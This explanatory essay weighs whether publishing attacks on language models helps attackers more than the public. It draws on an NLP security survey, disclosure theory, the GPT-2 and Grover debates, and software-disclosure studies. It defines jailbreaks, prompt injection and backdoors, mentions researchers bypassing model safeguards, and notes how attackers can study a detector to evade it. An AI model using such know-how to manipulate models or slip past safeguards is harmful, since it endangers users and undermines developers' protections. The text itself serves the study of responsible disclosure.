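# Does research on attacks against language models help attackers more than the public?

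## Attack research and the claim that it favours attackers

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text to continue, answer or act on the text it receives. Attack research finds, measures or demonstrates ways to make a model fail that its developer or user would not want. University groups, security companies and model developers do this work, and many of them publish their results as papers, often with the code they used. The usual justification is that engineers cannot repair a weakness, and users cannot guard against it, until somebody has described it.

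However, anyone can read about a published weakness, including people who would exploit it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, surveyed 80 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that such work "may benefit would-be attackers more than the public". They expected already marginalised communities to suffer most. The researchers, who work at Aalborg University, the IT University of Copenhagen and the chip maker Nvidia, want the field to continue, but with better habits.

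### Attacks, parties and terms

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the interest of the person it is working for. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would read it the same way, but the change leads a model to a wrong answer. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and sets off later with a trigger. Data reconstruction recovers private or training text from a model, or from the numerical representations it computes from text.

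Different attacks harm different people. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot, any victims are third parties, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, likewise distinguishes attacks by a system's main user from "indirect" attacks, which arrive through outside material. It puts attacks that get round an owner's restrictions on a system in a separate category, "misuse enablement". The other aims it lists are disrupting a service, corrupting its output and extracting confidential information.

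An attacker is a person or group that would use such a failure to cause harm, so a researcher who only demonstrates the failure is not an attacker. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm: model developers, firms that deploy the models, security staff and other researchers. The public is everyone whom a failure could hurt, including people who have never used a chatbot. Members of the public rarely read attack papers. They benefit from one only if a defender acts on it, whereas an attacker can use it directly. This matters for the claim because Lent and colleagues compare attackers with the public, but nearly all their evidence concerns what researchers do or fail to do for defenders.

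Misuse here means using a method or code for criminal ends. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing after an agreed time or a fix. Public disclosure means making the flaw known to everyone, for example in a journal or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Coordinated disclosure normally ends in public disclosure, so the choice between them is mostly about order and timing.

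The alternative to both is "security through obscurity", the hope of staying safe by keeping a flaw secret. According to Lent and colleagues, security researchers have largely rejected it because secrets are hard to keep, secrecy breeds false confidence, and science depends on openness. They also concede that criminals benefit from the same openness and that bystanders can get hurt.

### What the survey counted

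The 80 papers come from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the main conferences and journals in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Lent and colleagues searched it for "security" together with "adversarial", "backdoor", "data recreation", "inversion" or "instance encoding". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid tilting the sample towards either. They went through the results in order of relevance, keeping papers whose titles clearly fitted and checking the abstract when a title left doubt. A search in January 2024 gave 60 papers from 2019 to 2023, and a second in November 2024 added 20 from 2024. All had passed peer review.

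They coded each paper by hand. They labelled it as attack, defence or both from the title and abstract alone, so a paper that presents an attack there and proposes a defence only later counts as an attack. To find discussion of ethics, misuse and coordinated disclosure, they read the sections where these topics usually appear, then searched the rest of the text for keywords. For code, they followed the link and checked whether the repository was empty.

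Of the 80 papers, 41 do not discuss ethics, 37% mention misuse, and none reports coordinated disclosure. About 36% have no usable public code, including five papers with a dead link or an empty repository. English is among the languages tested in 97%. Lent and colleagues also list how they classified each paper, so readers can separate the 50 papers that present an attack (six of which also present a defence) from the 30 that present only a defence.

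| | Presents an attack (50) | Defence only (30) | All (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 23 | 18 | 41 |
| Mentions misuse | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Reports coordinated disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No usable public code | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Tests no human language but English | 42 | 30 | 72 |

Attention to misuse also varies with the subject. Misuse comes up in 19 of the 33 papers on backdoors, but in only 8 of the 33 on adversarial examples and 3 of the 14 on data reconstruction. Researchers disagree about whether their work carries risk. Some, mostly people who had built defences, said their work was harmless or impossible to misuse, but one team warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it. Lent and colleagues reasonably ask how a field can minimise harm when its members disagree about whether there is any.

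### The argument behind the claim

None of these figures is a comparison of benefits. When Lent and colleagues state that attackers may gain more than the public, they refer the reader to their account of the norms of computer security, not to their results. The reasoning is that security researchers developed certain habits because those habits keep criminals from profiting by published flaws, that NLP researchers have not taken the habits over, and that criminals may therefore profit. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

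1. Researchers publish flaws in language models without first warning the people who could fix them, so attackers and developers learn of a flaw at the same moment.
2. Attackers then move faster, because exploiting a new flaw is what they are there for, while defenders have alerts, incidents and infrastructure to look after.
3. Where a paper comes without code, anyone who wants to use the attack or test against it must rebuild it. Attackers will find the time and defenders may not, so missing code widens the gap.
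4. Researchers test little besides English, which leaves the weaknesses of models in other languages open to whoever looks for them.

The conclusion does not follow from these four alone. It also requires that attackers gain something new from the papers, that the flaws be exploitable in systems people use and, above all, that the harm outweigh the value of the repairs and defences that come out of the same papers. Lent and colleagues were right to write "may", because they collected no data on any of this. They recorded what researchers wrote about their own conduct, which does not show whether the research did harm. Papers that never mention ethics could do no damage, and papers with conscientious ethics statements could still equip criminals.

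### How well the premises hold

The most striking result is the absence of any reported coordinated disclosure. Thirty of the papers offer only a defence and would normally have no new flaw to report, so the relevant figure is zero out of 50. Some researchers may have warned developers without mentioning it in print. The word search could also have missed a sentence in the body of a paper, since it covered "disclose", "contact", "reach", "communicate" and "company", but not "report" or "notify". Still, a researcher who has warned a developer has every reason to say so, and it is hard to believe that many of the 50 papers left out such a warning.

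In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found that 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, compared with 51% of the NLP sample, though many of the 839 were theoretical or proposed better designs, and reported no specific flaw. But 257 papers, about 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. At that rate, about 18 papers in the NLP sample would have done so. The two fields are not closely matched, because security researchers more often test products that have a vendor. Still, the comparison suggests that NLP researchers lag behind on disclosure, but not on ethical reflection in general.

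The choice of target explains part of the lag. Many of the surveyed papers attack BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released years ago, or small models that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody outside the laboratory uses these small models, so there is no one to warn and nothing for a criminal to break into. Lent and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that BERT and RoBERTa are still widely used and that the same omission appears in papers on newer proprietary models, such as OpenAI's. They could add that some attacks are what NIST calls transferable, meaning that they also affect models other than the one they were found on, so a method developed on an obsolete model may work on a current one.

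It is unclear how often that happens with the attacks in this sample. Backdoors, the subject of 33 of the papers, require the attacker to gain some control over a model's training data or the model itself. For that reason, NIST regards attacks through corrupted training as difficult to mount in the real world, although it adds that attacks on generative models may require control of only a relatively small share of the data. A sound paper on backdoors can therefore still give most criminals nothing they can use.

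Research in a neighbouring field makes it less likely that disclosures are missing only because researchers study obsolete models. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems for testing purposes. In nine of them, the researchers got round a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none of the nine reports telling the model's provider. Three other papers mention contact with a provider about dangerous capabilities that the researchers had observed. Of the 54 papers, 57% recognise that the work could serve criminals and 15% report a concrete measure against it, a pattern similar to the one in the survey. The audit covers research that uses models to attack other systems, not research on attacking models, so it cannot stand in for a count of jailbreak papers.

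The premise that attackers act faster than defenders after disclosure rests on a figure from the security company Rapid7, cited by Lent and colleagues, that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. But Rapid7 (2022) also found that 52% of the widespread threats of 2021 began with a zero-day exploit, meaning that attackers used the flaw before the vendor had a patch for it. In those cases, the first attackers knew about the flaw before it was disclosed, and defenders learned from the disclosure about attacks already under way.

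The average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 42 days in 2020 to about 12 in 2021. TechTarget, a trade news outlet, reported that this did not necessarily mean attackers had become faster at turning disclosures into exploits, because more of them were using zero-days. The figures for 2022 are mixed. Rapid7 (2023) traced 43% of widespread threats that year to zero-days, and found that attackers had exploited more than half of the vulnerabilities in its data within seven days of public disclosure. Defenders are certainly short of time, but these figures don't show how much of the shortage is due to publication. They also concern ordinary software, which a vendor can usually patch, rather than language models.

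Separating attacks from defences changes the premise about code the most. Of the 29 papers without usable code, 15 present only a defence. Their missing code deprives defenders of the remedy itself, which is a more direct loss than Lent and colleagues suggest. The worry that attackers will rebuild an attack while overworked engineers fall behind applies only to the other 14. Among the 50 papers with an attack, 36 have public code. That number is encouraging if the premise is right, but alarming if ready-made code mainly saves criminals the trouble of writing it. The survey has no evidence about who downloaded the code or what they did with it, so it cannot settle which view is right.

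Papers that present an attack also differ from defence-only papers in the languages they test. Eight papers test a human language other than English, and all eight present an attack, while none of the 30 defence-only papers tests one. This gives the premise some support, but determining what follows for speakers of those languages requires evidence from outside the sample.

There is also reason to doubt the sample's coverage. The five search terms are older and largely miss jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacks that people now associate with chatbots and agents. The restriction to peer-reviewed work excludes still more. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial number of papers in the field, particularly those on attack methods, appear as preprints. One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues on attacks against chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.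 Lent and colleagues fear that practice outside peer review may be substantially worse.

Jailbreak research may also differ from the surveyed work, since researchers who test a commercial chatbot can hardly overlook the company behind it. According to its disclosure statement, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported its jailbreak to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and received mixed responses. *ADVERSA* (2026), also about jailbreaks, gave no company advance notice, on the ground that the general approach was already public knowledge, and kept the exact prompts private. Two papers are too few to establish a disclosure rate, but they show that jailbreak researchers argue about disclosure in print, which none of the 80 surveyed papers does. Lent and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper from outside their sample, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues,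 who told OpenAI about their attack and published after the company had acted on it.

The sample covers the NLP conferences reasonably well. Using a separate citation search, Lent and colleagues estimated that those venues had published about 200 security papers, and the sample includes 70 of them, or 35%. The same search found 2,782 papers on the subject across all venues. The full sample of 80 is less than 3% of that total, was not drawn at random, and includes nothing published after November 2024. The results describe one research community up to that date, and applying them to attack research on language models as a whole requires an assumption that the survey gives no way to check.

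### What the authors want instead

Lent and colleagues do not argue against publishing, although people who quote the sentence about would-be attackers could easily read it that way. They call for more communication, asking researchers to warn developers 60 to 90 days before publication and, when appropriate, to release working code. They come closest to recommending silence when they ask researchers who decide that the code is too dangerous to share whether publishing the flaw is still warranted.

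This suggests that the claim has two readings, which are easy to confuse. The first is that attackers gain more from the research than the public does, and that the world would be better off without it. The second is that attackers gain more than they would if researchers gave warning, shared their defences and tested more languages. The survey is decent evidence for the second reading, at least for the NLP conferences. It offers almost no evidence for the first, which would require an estimate of what attackers and defenders would each have known and done if the papers had never appeared.

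## How to compare what attackers and defenders gain from a paper

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) base the comparison on the security value of disclosure, which is the harm that a publication prevents minus the harm that it makes possible. They consider AI research as a whole, of which attacks on language models are a small part. The security value depends on what researchers release and to whom. It may be positive if they only describe a flaw, but negative if they also release a ready-made tool for exploiting it.

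### What attackers gain

An attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway gains nothing from a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Some attackers have the expertise and money to discover a flaw themselves. Others learn about it from fellow attackers, so one skilled person can inform many who would never have found the flaw alone.

Attackers must also be able to understand and use what they read, which Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. Many criminals never read research or could not follow it. Those who understand a paper may still need a large investment and a lot of practical knowledge to do harm with it, though in extreme cases the paper contains everything required. Defensive papers can help attackers too, since an attacker who knows how a detector works can look for a way round it.

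The most skilled attackers can use almost anything in a paper, but they are also the most likely to know it already. The least skilled know little and can do little with what they read. Attackers in the middle gain the most because they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain by reading about it. If the release includes ready-to-run code, near-beginners gain as well.

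Most papers have several components that help different people. The central idea is most useful to strong groups that would have come close to finding it but failed. Code matters more to weaker groups, because a strong group can rebuild it from the description. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, help those who cannot afford the training. A paper can therefore still help weaker attackers even if hostile states could probably have found the flaw unaided, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by the most capable wrongdoers alone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies a similar test to the results of jailbreak testing, distinguishing releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

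### What defenders gain

A paper can help defenders by giving them an idea for a defence or by alerting them to a danger. Either is worth less if they already knew it or would have learned it without the paper, which is called counterfactual possession. A warning is therefore more useful when it identifies one of many hidden flaws than when it describes the only obvious way to misuse a technology, which defenders already know. Shevlane and Dafoe think that when the defenders are large technology companies, they are often the people most likely to make the discovery on their own, which reduces the benefit of telling them. The benefit also depends on defenders' absorption capacity, meaning whether someone will read the paper, understand it and have time to act.

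Three further factors apply only to defenders. One is how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives a reason to be pessimistic about that number. An attack paper has a clear story, since it shows that a key assumption behind a trusted system fails. A defence paper has to claim that a method withstands every attack the researchers tried, and the next team may break it. It is plausible, but hard to measure, that reviewers therefore accept attack papers more readily. If they do, a new attack may lead more researchers to look for further attacks than to fix the flaw behind the first.

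The comparison also depends on whether a solution exists. A superficial change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of the system's basic design. Defenders may be able to detect an attack but not stop it. A solution also has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can change its code once for everybody, whereas replacing a faulty type of lock means fitting a new one in every door.

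Nearly all these factors favor publishing flaws in ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding software flaws unaided, so they learn less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for publishing such flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

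Their counterexample is a 2003 paper about master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The researcher, who came from computer security, showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed computer security's custom of publishing flaws, but nobody could send out a patch for locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a design for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

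The more harm a flaw could cause, the more it matters whether disclosing it helps attackers or defenders more. A good decision about disclosure is therefore more valuable, and a bad one more harmful, when the flaw is in a service with a billion users.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often say that another group would soon have published the same result, or that their paper adds little to what is already published. Both are claims about counterfactual possession, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude them from the decision about whether to publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

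Suppose five groups hold the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects the other four to do so. Each group predicts the others correctly, and the result becomes public even if all five would have preferred to keep it private. Each group treated publication as inevitable, but it happened because they all reasoned this way.

A team that holds back a paper on its own may only lose the credit, because another group may publish the same attack. If that group is careless, defenders may also lose a careful warning. Anyone assessing the harm done by a particular past paper should therefore take into account the rival paper that would have appeared a month later. The effect of one team's decision doesn't help anyone choose a rule, though. A conference or a large laboratory can bind many researchers at once, so it makes more sense for them to ask what would happen if the whole field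 held back.

The argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print is harder to exclude, because no rule can recall earlier papers. But if a field accepts every small addition, its papers may together provide a complete attack. Even *ADVERSA* relied on earlier publications to justify not warning companies but withheld its exact prompts, because they could give attackers practical help with little benefit to research.

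### The dispute over GPT-2 and Grover

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI initially withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared they would lead to large amounts of fake news and reviews. It called its plan to release the model in stages an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Eric Zelikman defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

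Critics replied that anyone serious could build such a model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that training one in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to prove the point. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that these models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and researchers therefore needed access to them.

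In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study what a propagandist could do with one. Human raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it, scoring it 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human originals. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, telling them from human writing with about 92% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the best detector built on another model. The team argued for releasing generators because keeping them private would leave people with little recourse against attackers who built their own.

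In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, lead researcher Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for the release. Existing generators were too clumsy to do much damage without extensive human labour. A serious adversary could afford the $35,000 that the largest version cost, and would probably train something bigger. Research on defences needed the weights, because an online demonstration open enough to be useful would also be open to misuse.

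This is a strong argument because the released model is both the attack and the defence. But the experiments support it less than the headline figures suggest. The Grover detector that scored 92% was more than four times the size of the largest rival. At equal size, the gap shrinks to about 80% against 70%. Articles from a weaker generator could also provide part of the training data a detector needs. With only a few articles from the largest Grover to learn from, detection was no better than guessing, but adding articles by a smaller version raised accuracy to about 78%. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the Grover team had found a way for attackers to counter the detector. When the team filtered Grover's output through the detector first, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them.

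The cost estimates also prove less than critics of OpenAI supposed. The $50,000 estimate assumed that the builder could use OpenAI's published code and its description of the training data. It shows that withholding the weights adds little protection once everything else is public, but not that propagandists would have come up with GPT-2 themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise argue that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper even though very few could have had the idea.

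Zellers and his team at first gave the largest Grover only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 groups received it. Some months later they released it to everyone. They explained on the project's code page that they saw little harm in this because other groups had by then published several large models. That is the kind of reason Shevlane and Dafoe want to exclude. But Zellers agreed with them that researchers need a common rule, rather than each team making its own. He called his own vetting of applicants far from ideal and asked for community norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks before there were defences against them.

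### Earlier models: hidden pits and terrorists

People were weighing help to attackers against help to defenders before the dispute over language models began. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, set out to explain why soldiers value secrecy while programmers say that there is no security through obscurity. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but the second has seen the hole, or has heard about it from the first, and walks round it. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack and fails when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another. Attackers can do this with most computer systems. Surveillance is an exception, because a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without learning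 that it is there.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's later version (2004), which sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Keeping a jailbreak secret probably gives little protection, because anyone with an account can try one input after another on a chatbot at almost no cost and post whatever works. Backdoors are harder to try out, so a secret about them might last longer.

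Swire also noticed that advocates of openness tend to assume that attackers already know everything relevant. He compared this to the strongest form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. The security specialist Adam Shostack replied in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that the case for openness requires only that attackers have enough information to work out the rest. He added that it is hard to know how well the underground market supplies attackers with information, and that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions. Swire conceded that if partial information is enough for attackers, there is less reason for secrecy.

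*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) models the problem as two games between a government and terrorists. In one, the government decides whether to publish general information, such as the loads on power lines, that people can use to find weaknesses neither side knows about yet. Publication speeds up the search on both sides. Publishing is worthwhile when defenders find and repair weaknesses faster than terrorists find them. If the defenders are much faster, terrorists gain little by searching, so they strike sooner and hit less valuable targets.

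In the other game, the government already knows of a particular weak point. Telling people about it makes an attack more likely, but may also make an attack less likely to succeed. The solution is for the government to publish if the chance that the terrorists already know is above a threshold, which is lower the more publication improves the defence. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging roughly what terrorists know by asking whether people could notice the weakness casually. For example, anyone can see railway wagons of chemicals pass close to the US Capitol, but learning that airport swabs miss a certain explosive would take substantial research.

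In attack research, a general method for finding jailbreaks is like the data on power lines, and one working jailbreak is like the known weak point. The analogy is limited because the government Shapiro and Siegel describe has society's interests at heart and controls both the defence and the publication, whereas a researcher controls only the publication and can only hope that someone else repairs the flaw. Their support for openness also assumes that governments and society usually make better use of information than terrorists do, which is reasonable for a small underground group but needs separate evidence for the people who attack chatbots.

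### An invented example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the threshold. Suppose 100 attackers could exploit a flaw in a language model, and 60 of them already know about it. Each attacker who knows about the flaw does one unit of harm a month, and the model goes out of use after 15 months. If the developer learns of the flaw at the start, it releases a fix after three months that prevents 90% of the harm from then on.

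| What the researcher does | Months 1–3 | Months 4–15 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 60 × 3 | 60 × 12 | 900 |
| Publishes at once; a fix follows | 100 × 3 | 10 × 12 | 420 |
| Publishes at once; no fix is possible | 100 × 3 | 100 × 12 | 1,500 |
| Tells the developer, publishes after the fix | 60 × 3 | 10 × 12 | 300 |
| Tells the developer, never publishes | 60 × 3 | 6 × 12 | 252 |

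Immediate publication equips 40 new attackers but still halves the harm, because it leads to a fix that also stops most of the other 60. Without a fix, immediate publication is the worst choice in the table.

The better choice depends on *p*, the share of attackers who already know. Silence leads to harm of 1,500 × *p*, and immediate publication with a fix leads to harm of 420 whatever *p* is, so publication is better only if *p* is above 420 ÷ 1,500, or 28%. A slow or weak fix raises this threshold sharply. If the fix took nine months, immediate publication would lead to harm of 960 and the threshold would be 64%, so silence would be better if 60 attackers already knew. If the fix arrived on time but prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be exactly 60%, and the two choices would do equal harm with those 60 attackers.

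The harm from telling the developer first depends much less on *p*. Telling the developer first is better than silence when more than 10% of attackers know the flaw, and always better than immediate publication if the fix takes equally long either way. But publicity may make the developer fix the flaw faster. If a private warning produced a fix only after six months, the total harm from warning first would be 60 × 6 + 10 × 9 = 450, slightly more than from publishing at once.

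Telling the developer and never publishing does the least harm, 48 units less than publishing after a fix, because the 40 newcomers never learn of the flaw. The case for publishing after a fix therefore has to rest on benefits that the table omits.

Pressure on the developer is one of them. If the developer would release the fix in three months when facing publication but take four otherwise, the total for the private report comes to 60 × 4 + 6 × 11 = 306, and it loses its advantage. Shapiro and Siegel give examples of owners who needed such pressure. Power companies began to take stockpiling spare transformers seriously only after many articles had pointed out how vulnerable the grid was. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator left certain weapons out of the threats that power plants must withstand, because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against.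 According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire similarly concluded about software in 2006 that what a company has reason to disclose can differ widely from what would be best for everyone.

Publication also warns other developers. Suppose a second company's model has the same flaw and the same 100 attackers, and the company hears of the flaw only if the researcher publishes in month three. Its fix then arrives in month six, and the harm through its model is 60 × 3 + 100 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 570, compared with 900 if it never hears of the flaw. The total harm through both models is 870 if the researcher publishes after the first fix and 1,152 if the report stays private. Warning both companies privately would reduce it to 504, so this argument for publishing is strongest when a researcher cannot identify or reach everyone affected. A third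 benefit is that buyers who learn of the flaw can choose another model or keep this one away from sensitive work.

The example is crude in other ways. It keeps the number of attackers who know about the flaw at 60 for 15 months, but in reality others would keep finding it, so the example makes not publishing look better than it is. It treats all attackers as equally harmful, although the newcomers might do less damage than the experts. It also leaves each attacker's pace unchanged after publication, whereas *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and further than limited disclosure did.

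### What the comparison leaves out

A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its other benefits, particularly if the possible harm is small. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the benefits of science other than security, including economic growth, the progress of other research and civilian control over science. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, and it is hard to hold the laboratories to account without that.

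Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This may not apply to research on attacks against language models, because they were thinking mainly of people who use AI systems against others. In one example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A jailbreak or a prompt injection instead exploits a defect in a product, and the developer can change the product. In an appendix on accidental harm, Shevlane and Dafoe say that when the danger comes from a deficiency in the technology, a key remedy is to fix the technology.

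Models may nonetheless be harder to repair than ordinary software. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) apply the same factors to the decision to release a model's weights. They point out that developers often cannot tell where in a model a failure comes from, and that models have trouble distinguishing a prompt injection from ordinary input. People usually install a software update because it improves the program for them, but a safety update to a model often removes something it used to do, so some users have a reason to keep the old version. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, the developer cannot make them switch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* likewise treats disclosure as especially risky for attacks that work on open-weight models.

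The original worry also applies to jailbreaks that developers fail to fix. If criminals use one to write fraudulent emails, the people who receive them can protect themselves only by trusting email less, which is the kind of difficult change in social habits that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. The worry applies less to prompt injection, where the attacker deceives the model and any remedy must come from the people who build and deploy it.

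## What disclosure has done in software security

The example in the previous section used invented numbers for how many attackers know of a flaw, how soon the developer fixes it and how much the fix achieves. Researchers have measured versions of all three for ordinary software, though most of their data are more than ten years old.

When someone publishes a software flaw, more attackers learn of it and the vendor comes under pressure to patch it. The patch protects only the users who install it, and many install it late. The number of attacks after disclosure depends on all of these effects, so a rise does not by itself show that publishing was a mistake.

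### More attackers learn of the flaw

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, used records of the programs that 11 million Windows computers had downloaded since 2008. They looked up when malicious files that exploited known flaws had first appeared. For 18 flaws, these files appeared before anyone had disclosed the flaw. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers by the time they were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

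The upper figure may well exaggerate the effect. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Exploits for four of the flaws had reached only one computer each before disclosure, so even modest later use looks like an enormous increase. The study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. Still, the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose at least 183-fold, which the researchers attribute mostly to criminals reusing exploits that had already worked for others. Disclosure exposed attacks that had been going on for months against a few targets, but attacks on most other computers began only once the flaws were disclosed.

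*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on software flaws that were, at the time, secret, public without a patch, or public with one. The study used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so suspicious traffic is easy to recognise. It recorded attempts to exploit 328 flaws, picked at random from a public database, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried only 44 of the flaws during the study and ignored the rest, published or not.

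Arora and colleagues compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones. They estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. But the table behind these estimates appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, yet the table lists this as a rise of 1.96, and both estimates use that figure. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day, which is less than the reported standard error of 0.33, and a patch makes almost no difference.

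The study's regressions support the direction of the first result but not its size. With controls for fixed differences between flaws, publication added about 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch added a further 0.17. In regressions that also accounted for the time since publication and patching, attacks jumped on publication and then declined, while a patch for a known flaw cut them by about 31 a day. That reduction is hard to believe, because the average flaw in the sample attracted less than one attack a day. The study is reasonable evidence that publication increases attacks, but poor evidence of how large the increase is. It provides no evidence about flaws that stay secret for good, since every flaw in the sample came from a public database.

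### Vendors patch sooner

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how disclosure affects how quickly vendors release patches. They combined records from CERT, a centre that receives reports of flaws and warns the public, and SecurityFocus, a website where people often published flaws directly. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a constant 2% chance of releasing the patch each day, disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 5% and reduce the average wait from 50 days to a little over 20.

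This is the clearest measured benefit of publishing. Vendors have an obvious motive, because software companies lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products, according to research cited by Arora and colleagues. But researchers did not randomly assign which flaws were disclosed. A vendor may hurry to fix a serious flaw whether or not it is public, and the people who publish may choose particular kinds of flaw. Theory does not settle the matter either, as two game-theory analyses mentioned by Bilge and Dumitras reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would promptly follow disclosure.

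A faster patch is worth having only if its benefit outweighs the harm from extra attackers. The best evidence on this balance is Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which compares immediate public disclosure with coordinated disclosure. As the previous section mentioned, attacks spread faster and further after immediate disclosure, but the total number of attacks was about the same either way. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) explained in a post on the LSE's business blog, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, that attacks began sooner after immediate disclosure but also ended sooner. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, which a course summary on a Temple University website dates to 2006 and 2007.

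Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate disclosure also made defenders act faster, because attackers abandon a method once it stops working. This is plausible, but the alerts recorded what attackers did, not when firms installed defences. Attackers might also abandon a method to exploit a newer flaw. The same number of attacks can also do different amounts of damage. An early attack is more likely to hit an unpatched computer, and attacks after immediate disclosure reached more of the possible targets. The effect was also stronger in busy periods, when security staff had many flaws to deal with at once.

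Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication too, so the study is about when to publish and doesn't show that publishing has no effect on the number of attacks. Symantec's before-and-after figures are about what happens once a flaw becomes public. The two results are compatible, because disclosure can multiply the attacks on a flaw even if publishing some weeks earlier or later hardly changes the total.

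### Users install the patch late

A patch also discloses the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what the vendor changed. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after when the vendor released a patch at the same time. Arora and colleagues concluded that the information in patches helps attackers build working exploits. The averages cover only the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, and vendors may patch the most attractive flaws first, which would also shorten the interval.

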